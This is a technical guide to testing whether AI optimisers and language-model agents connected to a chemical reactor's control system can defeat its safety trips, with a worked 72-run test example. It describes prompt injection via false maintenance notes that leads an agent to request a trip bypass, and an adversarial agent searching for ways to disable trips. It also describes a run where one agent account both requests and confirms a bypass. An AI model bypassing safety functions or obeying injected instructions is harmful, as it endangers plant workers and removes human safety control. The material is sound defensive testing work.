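| Its host computer | Fill the memory or overload the processor | Delays and effects of shared hardware | The tester can't choose the resulting output |
| Its output | Replace the optimiser with a program that sends 215 °C | Whether the plant blocks that output | The computer load is unrealistic |

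Researchers often study input faults. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes an experiment with stuck-at faults, which hold a signal at a fixed value, in the inputs of a model that estimates a battery's charge. *FaultGene* (2026) combines input and host faults on a driving computer connected to a simulated road. It delays the time stamps on sensor data, shifts the sensors' assumed positions and flips individual bits in the processors.

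These methods are suitable for measuring a model's reliability. They are weak tests of the boundary between the AI and the safety function, because they test it only when the model makes the right kind of mistake. Suppose the optimiser sends a dangerous setpoint once in 10,000 hours on average. A tester would have to run it for about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If no dangerous setpoint appeared, the tester still wouldn't know whether the control system would have blocked one.

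A stand-in is a test program that replaces the AI component and sends chosen faulty outputs. It can send the dangerous setpoint in the first second, and again exactly when the reactor passes 210 °C. The test result also doesn't depend on how good the model is, so it still applies after retraining if the connection and permissions stay the same.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) used the same principle in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They changed the information that passed from the simulated car's perception system to its controller, without changing the perception system itself. In some runs they hid a real vehicle, and in others they added one that did not exist. They didn't need to know which sensor or model might cause such an error.

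The stand-in has to use the AI component's own account, network port and permissions, because a test from an account with fewer rights could pass only because it lacked those rights. It should also send its outputs from a point downstream of any filter that runs on the AI's computer. A faulty update could remove that filter, so the plant's own barriers have to work without it.

### What the stand-in misses

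A stand-in for the model may need less than 1% of a processor, while a large model can occupy a whole server. If the model shares that server with the gateway to the control system, a burst of calculation might delay the gateway's messages by several seconds, which a stand-in on a laptop would never do. Shared memory, power supplies and cooling create similar problems. The tester therefore has to run the real model at full load, or a program that uses as much computing power, while the stand-in sends its faulty outputs.

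Simulations can leave out timing failures. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant in 500 runs. They paused the plant's clock while each agent was deciding, so even an answer that took a minute reached the plant with no delay. They acknowledge this limitation, and the runs provide no evidence about late outputs.

The right delay to simulate is also hard to guess. When Nascimento and colleagues delayed the perception data by about 0.29 s, the odds of a collision did not change significantly, but a delay of about 0.58 s tripled them. Testing only the shorter delay would have missed this effect.

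A simple stand-in that sends a fixed list of messages also doesn't react to the plant, whereas the real optimiser might respond to a trip by opening the feed control valve. Testers can make the stand-in react by giving it the same plant data as the optimiser and a few deliberately bad rules, such as "if the feed stops, raise its setpoint to the maximum".

Simulator exercises that test AI advice to operators should include the real AI model. It can answer an operator's objections, so it may be more persuasive than a prepared message that blames a faulty sensor.

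### Choosing values for on/off signals

A stand-in for the AI can send any output, but test time is limited. Testers can often try every combination of on/off signals. Eight signals have 256 combinations, which take just over four hours at one minute each. Twenty signals have more than a million combinations, which would take about two years, so the tester has to use a fast simulation or first rule out signals that cannot affect the trip.

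The order of test inputs matters if the logic contains timers or remembers earlier states. A reset signal that changes from 0 to 1 can have a different effect from one that has been 1 all day. Eight binary signals have 65,280 possible changes from one combination to another, which would take about 45 days to test at one minute each. It is more practical to find the few signals that feed a timer or a stored state and test all the changes among those.

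A test can also cover every address. A device that uses Modbus, a common industrial protocol, has at most 65,536 writable registers. At ten writes a second, a stand-in can try them all in less than two hours. Trying every value in every register would take almost 14 years, but writing one value that differs from the current one is enough to show whether the AI's account can write to a register, as long as the tester reads the register afterwards. The test should run on a copy of the system, because a successful write could change a real limit.

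### Choosing values for continuous signals

Range checks tend to fail at their limits, so for the example's temperature setpoint, the tester would send 169.9, 170, 190 and 190.1 °C, followed by extreme numbers and NaN. The tester would then send step changes, such as a jump from 170 to 190 °C in a single message, and then ramps slow enough to avoid every rate alarm.

The ramp should go in the worst direction, which isn't always obvious. More feed makes the example reactor heat faster, so the tester would raise the feed and concentration together until a limit stops them. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the reaction absorbs heat. When the pressure first becomes too high, the safety logic stops the heating but keeps the feed running, because the feed carries away some of the heat. A setpoint that cut the feed at that point could raise the pressure further.

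Nascimento and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Shifting the perceived positions of other cars by 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but no shift to the left had a significant effect. Hiding or inventing the third car in the line reduced collisions. These results depend on the layout of one simulated junction, so it makes sense for a plant to test both directions unless the physics clearly rules one out.

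When a fault is injected can matter as much as its value. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) reports a delay fault in the accelerator pedal sensor of a simulated vehicle. The vehicle tolerated the fault for the first 120 seconds, but the engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds. With a pair of faults, the vehicle behaved incorrectly from 170 to 300 seconds, except for a recovery between 190 and 230 seconds. A tester who checked the pair only at 200 seconds might have recorded a pass. In the example reactor, the tester should start each fault before, during and after the temperature passes 210 °C, and record the valve position throughout.

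Testing every combination of continuous values soon becomes impractical. Five values for each of ten setpoints already give almost ten million combinations. Farooqui and Sangchoolie suggest using a search program to find the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and concentrating the injected faults there.

With a single variable, the tester can do this by repeated halving. To find the message rate at which the example's gateway starts to delay traffic, they would first try half the maximum of 148,800 messages per second, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the result. Eight runs locate the threshold to within 1,000 messages per second, compared with about 149 runs when testing in steps of 1,000. This assumes there is only one threshold, so a few extra runs at other rates are worthwhile.

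*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses a more general search to test learned controllers of industrial processes. For papermaking, it varies measurement noise, delay and drift together. A statistical model predicts the result at each untested point and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which helps to choose the next point to test. The search starts with 50 points and is limited to 200. A grid with only 20 values for each of the three variables would need 8,000.

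### Searching for an agent's worst sequence

An agent with 20 tools can call them in 3.2 million different five-step sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Testing the tools one at a time would miss the dangerous combinations. For example, if a reactor's high-temperature trip is inactive during cleaning, an agent could set the batch step to "cleaning" and then turn on the heating. Each command might be legitimate on its own, so the control system could accept both.

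The search is easier if the tester first lists the states that must never occur, such as an active bypass, a changed trip limit or a suspended trip in a full reactor. A program then tries sequences on a copy of the system and keeps those that come closer to one of these states. In the cleaning example, a sequence that changes the batch step already meets one of the two conditions, so the program would try more commands after it. Another AI agent can also search, with instructions to disable the trip by any means its account permits.

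Every run has to be repeatable so that engineers can investigate what went wrong. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its faults from recorded starting numbers, called seeds, so the same seed always produces the same faults. It injects timeouts, malformed outputs, outdated information and four other kinds of fault into the results that an agent's tools return. It tests wrong but plausible results separately, because they cause no ordinary software error.

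That benchmark applies the fault probability to each step, so longer tasks are harder. At 10% per step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault. A boundary test is simpler if it specifies exactly which message is wrong and when, because its purpose is to find a weakness, not to estimate how often it occurs.

### Instructions hidden in text

An agent that reads work orders, manuals or operators' notes may obey malicious instructions hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) considers this a credible threat once a language model reads plant text, and recommends never giving the model authority to execute commands.

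Suppose an attacker uses a false maintenance note to make the agent request a bypass of the low-flow trip. The request still has to go through the agent's account. If the stand-in has already sent the same request through that account and the plant blocked it, the reason for the request makes no difference, so the attack doesn't need a separate test at the output. The same applies to false sensor data and to a model that an attacker tampered with during training.

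This argument holds only if the tests include faults that coincide with a demand, because an attacker can choose the worst moment. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer may find other passwords on it and use them to send commands that the agent could not. An agent that can extend its own permissions or install new tools could also send commands beyond its original access. In both cases, the stand-in needs the wider access too, unless security engineers can show that nobody can obtain it.

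Prompt injection tests on the agent itself are still useful for finding out how easily someone can mislead it. That affects the number of bad setpoints and demands, and the quality of the advice operators receive.

### Checking that the fault took effect

A test will pass if the simulated fault never reaches the plant. For example, if a firewall blocks the stand-in because it doesn't recognise the test laptop, all twelve failures will appear harmless, even though messages from the AI's real computer might have got through. The tester therefore needs a record of each message at the point where it enters the control system.

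Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built this check into *EAST*, a method for testing AI-controlled robots in simulation. *EAST* changes the robot's camera images, instructions, surroundings, actions or timing, then uses the simulator's records to verify that the change happened. The tests covered six tasks, such as handing over a block, and two AI models. The method generated tests for all 74 possible combinations of task, model and fault type but obtained valid evidence for only 63. Without the check, the other 11 could have been mistaken for successful tests.

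They also ran 1,600 faults with two comparison runs each, one with the injection software active but changing nothing and one repeating the fault exactly. The first comparison shows whether the test equipment itself causes a problem.

Nascimento and colleagues compared 8,695 normal runs with 9,661 runs in which the injection software was on, and reported that the closest distance to another car fell from 8.62 m to 7.02 m. But in their "permanent" condition, the software decided at the start of each run whether to inject the fault, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so on average only about 18% of these runs would have contained a fault. The closest distance in this condition still fell by an average of 1.73 m. If the runs without a fault had matched the normal runs, the distance in the runs with a fault would have had to fall by about 9.5 m, which is more than the original 8.62 m. Something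 other than the faults must therefore have differed between the two groups, possibly the injection software itself.

The collision results are more convincing, because fault probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while 50% multiplied them by 8.53. Hiding a vehicle was the most dangerous fault type and multiplied the odds by 5.20. This figure includes runs in which the fault never occurred, so the effect of an actual missed vehicle is probably larger. The danger of a hidden vehicle is also a reason to take seriously a plausible but wrong "all normal", which contains no error that a format check could catch.

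For the example reactor, the tester would first run the stand-in with ordinary setpoints and confirm that the trip takes its usual 17.5 s. If the trip is slower, the test equipment is causing the delay.

Task success is also a poor guide to safety. When Tian and colleagues allowed each testing method 600 tests, 82 valid EAST runs completed the robot's task despite a safety violation. A reactor could likewise finish its batch on time with a bypass active, so the tester has to check the safety function separately from production.

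### Language models on simulated chemical plants

Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant produces acetone and has 11 safety functions. An agent can change setpoints, start spare pumps and request some resets, but it can't alter a trip limit or bypass a safety function. The software rejects unknown commands, unknown targets, malformed requests and setpoints outside the permitted range. Safety commands then override whatever remains. This is close to what the example reactor needs.

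The tests covered four language models in 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults, such as a stopped pump or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases. With three of the models and some form of checking, it stopped in 5 to 8. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 cases when nothing checked the model's decisions, in 15 when the same model reviewed them, and in 7 when fixed rules did. Each case was run only once, so the difference between 13 and 15 may be chance, but having the model review its own decisions didn't help much.

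Most of these stops were trips, so they measure how well an agent avoids demands on the SIS. They provide little evidence of non-interference, because the simulator gives the safety logic priority by design and supplies it with the true state of the plant, which rules out shared-sensor faults. A tester on a real plant has to establish both properties.

Rosenthal's column used a different kind of barrier, a fixed-rule program that simulated the next 30 minutes before accepting a setpoint and checked the result against nine constraints. If the simulation itself failed, the program blocked the setpoint. It blocked none of 120 proposals at the normal operating point, a useful check for needless interventions. Across a larger set of 250 runs, it intervened 590 times and corrected 318 actively harmful proposals.

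However, 534 of the 590 interventions occurred where the target for product quality was exactly at a safety limit. Even a well-behaved model could not operate there, because the program treated its normal proposals as violations. Operators of a plant with the same problem would have a strong reason to switch the barrier off. Besides the twelve failures, the stand-in should therefore send correct setpoints close to each limit, and the plant should accept them.

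## Running the integration tests

An integration test combines a simulated AI failure with a demand on the safety function and checks whether the safety system still trips the process in time. Engineers run these tests in stages, starting with software alone and ending with the installed equipment, so that most mistakes turn up early, when they are easy to fix and can't hurt anyone.

### The order of the stages

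In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies recommend testing AI systems in stages. Owners should first test an AI system on infrastructure built for testing, where crude models allow fast repetition. They should then use more realistic equipment outside production, including hardware in the loop, where a real controller receives its signals from a simulated process. The AI system should enter production for further tests only after enough testing elsewhere. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI systems in general, so the detailed requirements for testing an SIS come from IEC 61511.

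| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The logic of the safety program | Logic errors, dangerous process states, many combinations of failures | Real delays, permissions and wiring |
| Bench | Safety controller and gateway | Response under heavy traffic, accepted and refused writes | Sensors, valves, differences between bench and plant |
| Factory acceptance test | The cabinet that the plant will receive | Assembly, interfaces, loss of power | Field equipment, and usually the AI's real connection |
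| Site validation | Everything except the hazardous process | The whole path from sensor to valve | Behaviour with reactants, effects of later changes |
| Live plant | Everything | Whether permissions and versions still match, part of the valve's movement | A full trip, unless the owner accepts a shutdown |

Simulation is the only safe way to test a cooling failure in a full reactor. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that virtualised controllers, which run a controller's program on an ordinary computer, speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. Tests on a virtualised controller can show that the trip logic ignores a false setpoint, but they can't show that the real controller responds within 0.5 s.

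On a bench, testers can flood the real safety controller with messages. The bench needs copies of the gateway, its list of permitted writes and the AI component's account, because these determine which messages reach the controller. Bench signals usually bypass the sensor, so the time limit for the high-temperature trip has to exclude the sensor's 5 s.

### The factory acceptance test

A factory acceptance test checks the assembled safety controller at the supplier's or integrator's site before it goes to the plant. Clause 13 of IEC 61511 covers this test and was only informative in the 2003 edition. Kenexis points out that the current text uses "shall", although its heading still reads "Recommendations", which the company's president considers a mistake. Planners must decide during safety planning whether a project needs a factory test. Some owners build the cabinet in its final position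 instead, and Kenexis expects them to make the same checks there.

The written test plan must cover normal functions, timing, interfaces, faulty conditions and loss of power. It must also state the pass criteria, the testers' competence, the procedure after a failed test and any dependence on other systems. The test must use a defined version of the safety controller, which Kenexis takes to include the wiring drawings as well as the program.

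The AI component is usually one of those other systems, and it is rarely at the factory. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reproduces IEC's 2003 guidance, recommends testing the communication between the control system and the SIS at this stage. A stand-in for the AI component can run on a laptop, so these tests can include AI outputs too. The stand-in must have the same account and permissions on the factory equipment that the AI component will have on site.

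Kenexis stresses the power test, in which testers cut one power supply, then all of them, and watch whether the system restarts in a safe state or opens valves as it resumes its earlier operation. For a non-interference test, the stand-in should keep sending a reset while the power returns. A safety controller that responds only to a change from 0 to 1 normally ignores a reset bit stuck at 1. After a restart, however, it may lose the earlier value and start from 0, so it could treat the stuck bit as a new command.

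The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends stress tests, which use abnormal loads and input sequences, only for SIL 3. The example's high-temperature function is SIL 2, but it makes sense to include stress tests anyway because an AI component can produce these conditions.

### Validation on site

Clause 15 covers validation, often called the site acceptance test, in which the owner shows that the installed SIS meets its specified requirements. The 2003 edition (IEC, 2003) requires the plan to include start-up, automatic and manual operation, resets, shutdown, maintenance and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. These conditions surely include a crashed or mistaken AI component. Testers must also check the response to invalid readings, the bypasses, the start-up overrides, the manual shutdown, and the loss and return of power or air. A contract that includes these checks should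 use the wording of the 2016 edition.

The 2003 edition also recommended verifying that non-safety functions, even when they malfunction, don't interfere with safety functions. The second edition added confirmation of non-interference to the general requirements for verification, according to IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), which explains the changes. The same report lists a common misunderstanding, that verification happens only at the factory test or just before start-up. IEC wants it done throughout the project, which supports testing in stages.

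The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows the validation team to rely on the factory tests of the safety program instead of repeating them if the team planned to do so, the program passed, and the version on site is identical to the one tested. The text still strongly recommends testing the complete path, because testing the safety controller and the field equipment separately is not equivalent.

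Kenexis explains that clause 11.8 permits testing either end to end or in segments, but that testing in segments requires great care. Suppose a temperature transmitter in the example reactor sends a signal scaled from 0 to 300 °C, while the safety controller interprets it as 0 to 250 °C. The transmitter passes its test, and so does the controller when a technician injects a signal scaled to 250 °C. Once connected, however, they turn a real 210 °C into a reading of 175 °C, and the trip would not come until the real temperature reached 252 °C, above the 235 °C at which harm becomes unavoidable. An AI assistant that edits one of the two ranges could cause this mismatch after both segments have passed.

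The AI component's permissions or the gateway's list may also have changed since the factory test, so the team should check them as carefully as the program version.

Contracts may use different names for these stages. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) covers a factory acceptance test, a site acceptance test and a site integration test for automation systems in general. An owner should check that at least one of these tests includes the AI component's connection, because each supplier may assume that another is testing it.

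### Limited tests on the live plant

If operating the final element on a running plant is impractical, the Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests testing it during a shutdown. Between shutdowns, technicians can operate the output relay or the solenoid, or move the valve partway. Partial movement shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it can close fully within 12 s.

Attempted writes need similar care, because a successful one could change a real trip limit. Writing the value already stored is safer. For example, if the limit is 210 °C and the safety controller accepts a write of 210 °C, engineers can see from its log that the route is open, and the limit stays the same. They should try even this on the bench first, because some controllers may react badly to any unexpected message.

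Real demands on the safety system also provide evidence. IEC's 2003 text requires owners to monitor what happens after each demand and to analyse any difference from the expected behaviour. Owners who also store the AI component's outputs can see what it was sending at the time, though real trips are too rare to replace deliberate tests.

### Testing the fallback

An AI component will sometimes fail or need to be switched off during operation. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant defaults to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits, and to specify in contracts when the operator can disable AI features. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it, so a fallback test should include the operators as well as the software.

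In the example reactor, the tester can stop the optimiser during a grade change, when the plant switches from one product specification to another. The control system waits 2 minutes for a valid setpoint and then returns to 180 °C at 1 °C per minute. If the working setpoint is 190 °C, the fallback takes 12 minutes. At the worst heating rate, the time available is 50 s. The fallback can keep a slow problem from becoming a demand, but it is too slow to protect against a fast one, and the SIS has to work during the fallback.

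The agencies also advise that safety procedures explain how to "bypass or replace" an AI system. On a plant with an SIS, the procedure needs a different word from "bypass", such as "switch off", because an operator in a hurry, or an agent that reads the procedure, might take an instruction to bypass the AI system as an instruction to bypass the safety function.

### One run, step by step

The following steps are for a run on the example reactor during site validation. Water replaces the reactants and flows through the feed line at normal pressure.

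1. Record the versions of the safety controller's program and firmware, the control system's configuration, the gateway's list, the AI model and the stand-in. Also record the AI component's instructions and permissions.
2. Read the active bypasses and forced values from the safety controller itself and confirm that there are none.
3. Start the AI failure and confirm that it reaches the control system.
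4. After one minute, create a demand at the sensor.
5. Measure the time from the moment the real temperature or flow passes the trip limit until the feed valve is fully shut.
6. Keep the AI failure going for another 10 minutes and check that the valve stays shut.
7. Stop the failure, return the sensors to service, reset the trip by hand, and check again for bypasses and forced values. A second person repeats this check.

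The second step must come before the third. A bypass that appears after the AI failure starts may be the fault the tester is looking for. If a technician removes it before the demand, the run will pass and the tester may miss the fault.

Goteti's *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* recommends creating a demand at the sensor by simulating the process condition at the sensing device rather than electronically at the transmitter. To simulate high temperature, the tester can put the thermocouples in an electrically heated block with protective wells like the reactor's, because the wells slow the response. To simulate low flow, the tester can close a hand valve in the coolant line.

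The block should heat at about the reactor's worst-case rate of 0.5 °C per second. An error of 1 °C in the reference thermometer then shifts the start of the timing by 2 s. At 0.05 °C per second, the same error would shift it by 20 s, which is longer than the whole trip takes.

Heating all three thermocouples at once would hide a broken one, because the safety controller needs only two votes. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists redundant channels among the things an inadequate test method can miss. The tester should heat two thermocouples at a time and change the pair between runs.

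*Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) recommends that each procedure state the expected response time, the tolerance on the trip limit and clear pass criteria, and that a senior, competent person try out a new procedure before others use it. If a later calibration shows that a test instrument is faulty, technicians have to recheck all equipment they tested with it since its last successful calibration. In the example, a faulty reference thermometer could put every high-temperature run in doubt.

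### Why every run needs a demand

Without a demand, the feed valve stays open whether the safety function is healthy or disabled. Even if a tester sends all twelve failures for a week and the valve never closes, that is no evidence that the reactor is still protected. Such a test can reveal needless trips, and the logs may show an unexpected write.

It is easy to accept a test in which the AI fails and the plant keeps running, because that result seems reassuring and is good for production. A useful result for the safety function is that the plant stops when the AI has failed and the temperature passes 210 °C.

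If the tester changes only the control system's copy of the temperature reading, a high temperature on the operator's screen isn't a demand on the safety instrumented system (SIS). The safety controller still receives 180 °C from the thermocouples and correctly does nothing. An inexperienced tester might then record that the SIS failed or, worse, decide that the trip isn't part of the test.

### Planting a fault to check the rig

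The test rig consists of the stand-in, the heated block, the timers and the software that records the results. The rig can have faults of its own, so the tester should plant a fault in the safety function and check whether the rig detects it. If the rig passes the broken function, its other passes can't be relied on.

Three planted faults check different parts of the example's rig:

| Planted fault | Correct result | Result from a badly built rig |
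|---|---|---|
| Bypass on the high-temperature function | Valve stays open | Pass, if the rig reads an old or forced valve position |
| Trip limit of 230 °C | Valve shut after 57.5 s | 12 s, if timing starts when the controller trips |
| Extra delay of 10 s between controller and valve | Valve shut after 27.5 s | 5.5 s, if timing stops at the controller's output |

The 57.5 s is the 40 s the temperature takes to rise from 210 to 230 °C plus the usual 17.5 s. A rig that starts timing at the trip misses those 40 s. One planted bypass would not have exposed that mistake, so the tests need more than one planted fault.

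Ideally, a colleague plants the faults without telling the tester which runs contain them. This also checks whether people still read the results carefully after forty passes in a row. The colleague must keep a list of the faults and remove them all before any reactant enters. A run without an AI failure should then return to 17.5 s.

### The 72 runs

The example's test sheet combines the twelve AI failures from the previous table with three operating modes (start-up, steady running and grade change) and two demands (high temperature and low coolant flow). This makes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 runs. At half an hour each, they take 36 hours, or about a working week.

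The modes matter because the SIS itself can behave differently in each. In this invented plant, the SIS automatically suspends the low-flow trip while the coolant pump starts, so the tester must wait until the trip is active again before reducing the flow. A separate check shows whether the suspension ends on time.

A language-model agent now guides operators through start-ups and grade changes, using an account on the control system's operator stations. The plant also has no one-way link. Operators set bypasses from their usual screens through the three-message exchange, and a hardwired switch must enable them. The start-up procedure includes turning this switch on. The low-flow trip has no bypass command because the SIS suspends that trip automatically.

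The pass limit for every run is 25 s, half of the 50 s available for the high-temperature trip. This is stricter than necessary for low flow, because if the cooling fails at 180 °C, the reactor takes 110 s to reach 235 °C even at the worst heating rate.

To catch smaller delays, the tester first makes six baseline runs without an AI failure, one for each combination of mode and demand. The high-temperature trip takes 17.5 s in all three modes, and the low-flow trip takes 14.5 s because its sensor is faster. A run that is more than 1 s slower than its baseline doesn't count as a pass until someone has explained the difference, even if it meets the 25 s limit.

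These are some of the rows from the completed sheet:

| Run | Mode | AI failure | Demand | Time to shut (limit 25 s) | Change from baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-up | Silence | High temperature | 17.6 s | +0.1 s | Pass |
| 18 | Start-up | Flood of messages | Low flow | 14.7 s | +0.2 s | Pass |
| 19 | Start-up | Repeated bypass or reset requests | High temperature | Did not shut | None | **Fail** |
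| 20 | Start-up | Repeated bypass or reset requests | Low flow | 14.5 s | 0.0 s | Pass |
| 41 | Steady running | Flood of messages | High temperature | 17.9 s | +0.4 s | Pass |
| 43 | Steady running | Repeated bypass or reset requests | High temperature | 17.5 s | 0.0 s | Pass |
| 67 | Grade change | Repeated bypass or reset requests | High temperature | 17.6 s | +0.1 s | Pass |

The sheet covers only single failures that start one minute before the demand. Starting each failure during and after the demand as well would triple the number of runs to 216. Testing the twelve failures in pairs would need another 396 runs, because there are 66 pairs. The bench is well suited to testing the different starting times, and simulation to testing the pairs.

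The 72 runs also exercise the valve, which probably moves more freely after closing dozens of times in a week than after standing open for a year. For an existing valve, the first closing time, measured before anyone has cleaned or moved it, is therefore the best indication of how it would have performed in a real emergency. Green and Bell recommend recording the condition of equipment both as found and as left.

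### The run that failed

In run 19, the stand-in uses the agent's account to request a bypass of the high-temperature function. The safety controller returns the request for confirmation. The stand-in confirms it from the same account, and the controller sets the bypass. A minute later, the thermocouples pass 210 °C. The feed valve is still open after 25 s, and still open after 50 s, when harm would have become unavoidable in a reactor heating at the worst rate.

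The fault is that a single account can send both the request and the confirmation. No component broke down. The safety controller followed its program when it received a valid request and a valid confirmation while the enable switch was on.

Runs 43 and 67 passed only because the enable switch was off in those modes. That is weak protection on a plant where someone may forget to turn the switch off after start-up. Run 20 passed because the agent had no command that could bypass the low-flow trip, which is stronger protection.

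The combination from run 19 had passed on the bench because no enable switch was connected there. The safety controller's input for the switch stayed off, so the controller rejected every bypass. This small difference from the plant hid the fault until site validation.

Several shortcuts on site would have hidden it too. The test would have passed if the stand-in had sent the request but not the confirmation, or if the run had included no demand and checked only the valve. If the owner had saved time by doing only 12 of the 72 runs, chosen at random, the chance of including run 19 would have been one in six.

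The tester now removes the bypass, confirms with a plain run that the trip works, and records the failure. Kenexis advises deciding in advance whether to fix faults on the spot or collect them in a list. IEC's 2003 text requires a record of the difference between expected and actual results, and of the decision to continue or request a change. In this example it is better to finish the sheet before fixing anything, because if engineers changed the bypass logic after run 19, the first 19 runs and the remaining 53 would apply to different versions of the system.

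### How a test can mislead

Many optimisers have an advisory mode, in which they display setpoints but don't apply them. Engineers often use it during installation, and it is easy to leave on. If it is left on, false setpoints have no effect, and the runs that depend on them pass for the wrong reason. A stand-in may not solve this, because the setting may be in the control system. Before the first run, the tester should send an ordinary setpoint, such as 181 °C, and check that the working setpoint changes.

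A simulator may connect the stand-in directly to the control system and skip the gateway. The test may then report a dangerous write that the real gateway would have blocked, which wastes time but does no harm. It may also miss a gateway that forwards old messages after a restart or delays valid ones under heavy load. The tester can check that messages pass through the gateway by looking for the same message in the records of both the gateway and the control system.

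Forced values are more dangerous because they can outlast the test. If a temperature input is still forced to 180 °C after the last run, the plant starts up without its high-temperature protection. During testing, that forced input prevents the trip, so the run fails and somebody investigates. But if a technician has forced the valve output to "closed" for an earlier check, the valve is already shut, and a rig that doesn't confirm the valve was open at the start records a pass.

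IEC's 2003 text therefore requires that all forces be removed and all bypasses returned to normal before the hazards are present. Operations Engineer adds that testers may also have used field valves or devices that jam a valve in place, and recommends that a second person check. Software lists don't show mechanical jams, so this check has to include inspecting the valve in person.

Timing the trip at the safety controller's output is misleading because it leaves out the time the valve takes to close. In the example, the controller switches its output 5.5 s after the temperature passes 210 °C, including the sensor's delay. If the valve sticks and takes 40 s to close, the time measured at the controller is still 5.5 s, but the whole trip takes 45.5 s and should fail the 25 s limit.

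Even a signal that the valve has closed may not be enough. Green and Bell mention tests that don't check whether a valve closes fully and seals as tightly as required, and tests done outside normal process conditions. They calculate the effect of such gaps for a component that has one hidden dangerous failure per ten million hours and is tested yearly. If each test finds only 90% of these failures, the component's average PFD after ten years is 0.00083 instead of 0.00044. In the example, the tester can measure the water flow downstream of the closed valve to detect a leak.

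People who test a system they built can mislead themselves by repeating their own assumptions in the tests. The engineer who programmed the bypass exchange probably assumed that an operator would send the confirmation, and would naturally write a test in which an operator sends it, which would pass. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends more independent reviewers for safety programs at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The reviewer can be another member of the development team for SIL 1, but should be someone outside that team for SIL 2 and someone from an independent department for SIL 3.

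These recommendations cover verifying the safety program, but they are a reasonable minimum for non-interference tests too. The example's SIL 2 function would then need a tester from outside the team that programmed the safety controller. The tester should also be independent of the team that connected the AI component, because that team chose the component's permissions and is likely to assume that nobody would use them to confirm a bypass. The builders still need to be available because they know which messages the system accepts. They can help write the stand-in, but someone else should decide what it sends and whether the run has passed.

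## What the results prove and how the safety case records them

Of the example's 72 runs, 71 passed and run 19 failed. Suppose engineers repair the bypass exchange, repeat the whole sheet and get 72 passes. It is tempting to turn that result into a probability. If every run has the same chance p of failing, and the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sheet would occur only 5% of the time:

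(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure chance | Test time at half an hour per run |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% | 36 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 300 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures, 300 demands without a failure for a PFD below 0.01 and 3,000 for a PFD below 0.001.

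By this measure, 72 clean runs would support a claim of SIL 1 at best. The example's high-temperature function has a PFD of 0.005, and testing alone would take 600 clean runs, or about eight working weeks, to show that figure. The original sheet, with its one failure, gives an upper limit of 6.4%.

Even these modest figures overstate the hardware's reliability. The PFD in IEC 61508 is the time average of a probability that follows a saw-tooth curve, lowest just after a test and highest just before the next. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the passage from the standard's definition that explains this. All 72 runs took place in one week, at the bottom of the curve, so they can't show whether a thermocouple will still work in month eleven.

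### Why design faults escape the arithmetic

Run 19 failed because of how the bypass exchange works, so it will fail whenever someone repeats it under the same conditions. Run 43 sent the same messages with the enable switch off, and it will pass every time. A tester could repeat run 43 and get 3,000 passes, which would put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate even though the fault was still there.

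Software that fails on a given input fails every time it receives that input. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still have a place, because the inputs may arrive at random. A software failure rate is the rate at which inputs that cause failures arrive.

That rate can change without any change to the software. Suppose one demand in five comes during start-up, and the agent sets a bypass in one start-up in 50. The fault then disables the high-temperature function in 0.4% of demands, which nearly doubles its PFD. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions and it starts setting a bypass in every second start-up, the figure rises to 10% with no change to the SIS.

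Ladkin and Littlewood allow the arithmetic only if the testers detect every failure and future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones. They insist on "identical" rather than "similar" distributions, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that stops the safety function from working properly. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on. The supplier's operating history doesn't contain that combination, so it shows no failures. A new user whose inputs include the combination but otherwise match that history will see regular failures.

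The enable switch in the example does much the same. The condition is even harder to meet with a language-model agent, because its inputs include free text that may never repeat.

The testers chose failures that they thought might defeat the trip, so the 72 runs aren't a sample of normal operation. Passing all 72 is better evidence than 72 days of operation without incident, but the 4.1% isn't a percentage of any known set of events.

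### Failure-free hours

Companies sometimes cite years of operation without a dangerous failure, instead of test results, as proof that a product is reliable. For functions in continuous or frequent use, IEC 61508-1 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Dividing 3 by that limit gives the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence that the function meets the limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% confidence | Years for one unit at 95% |
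|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
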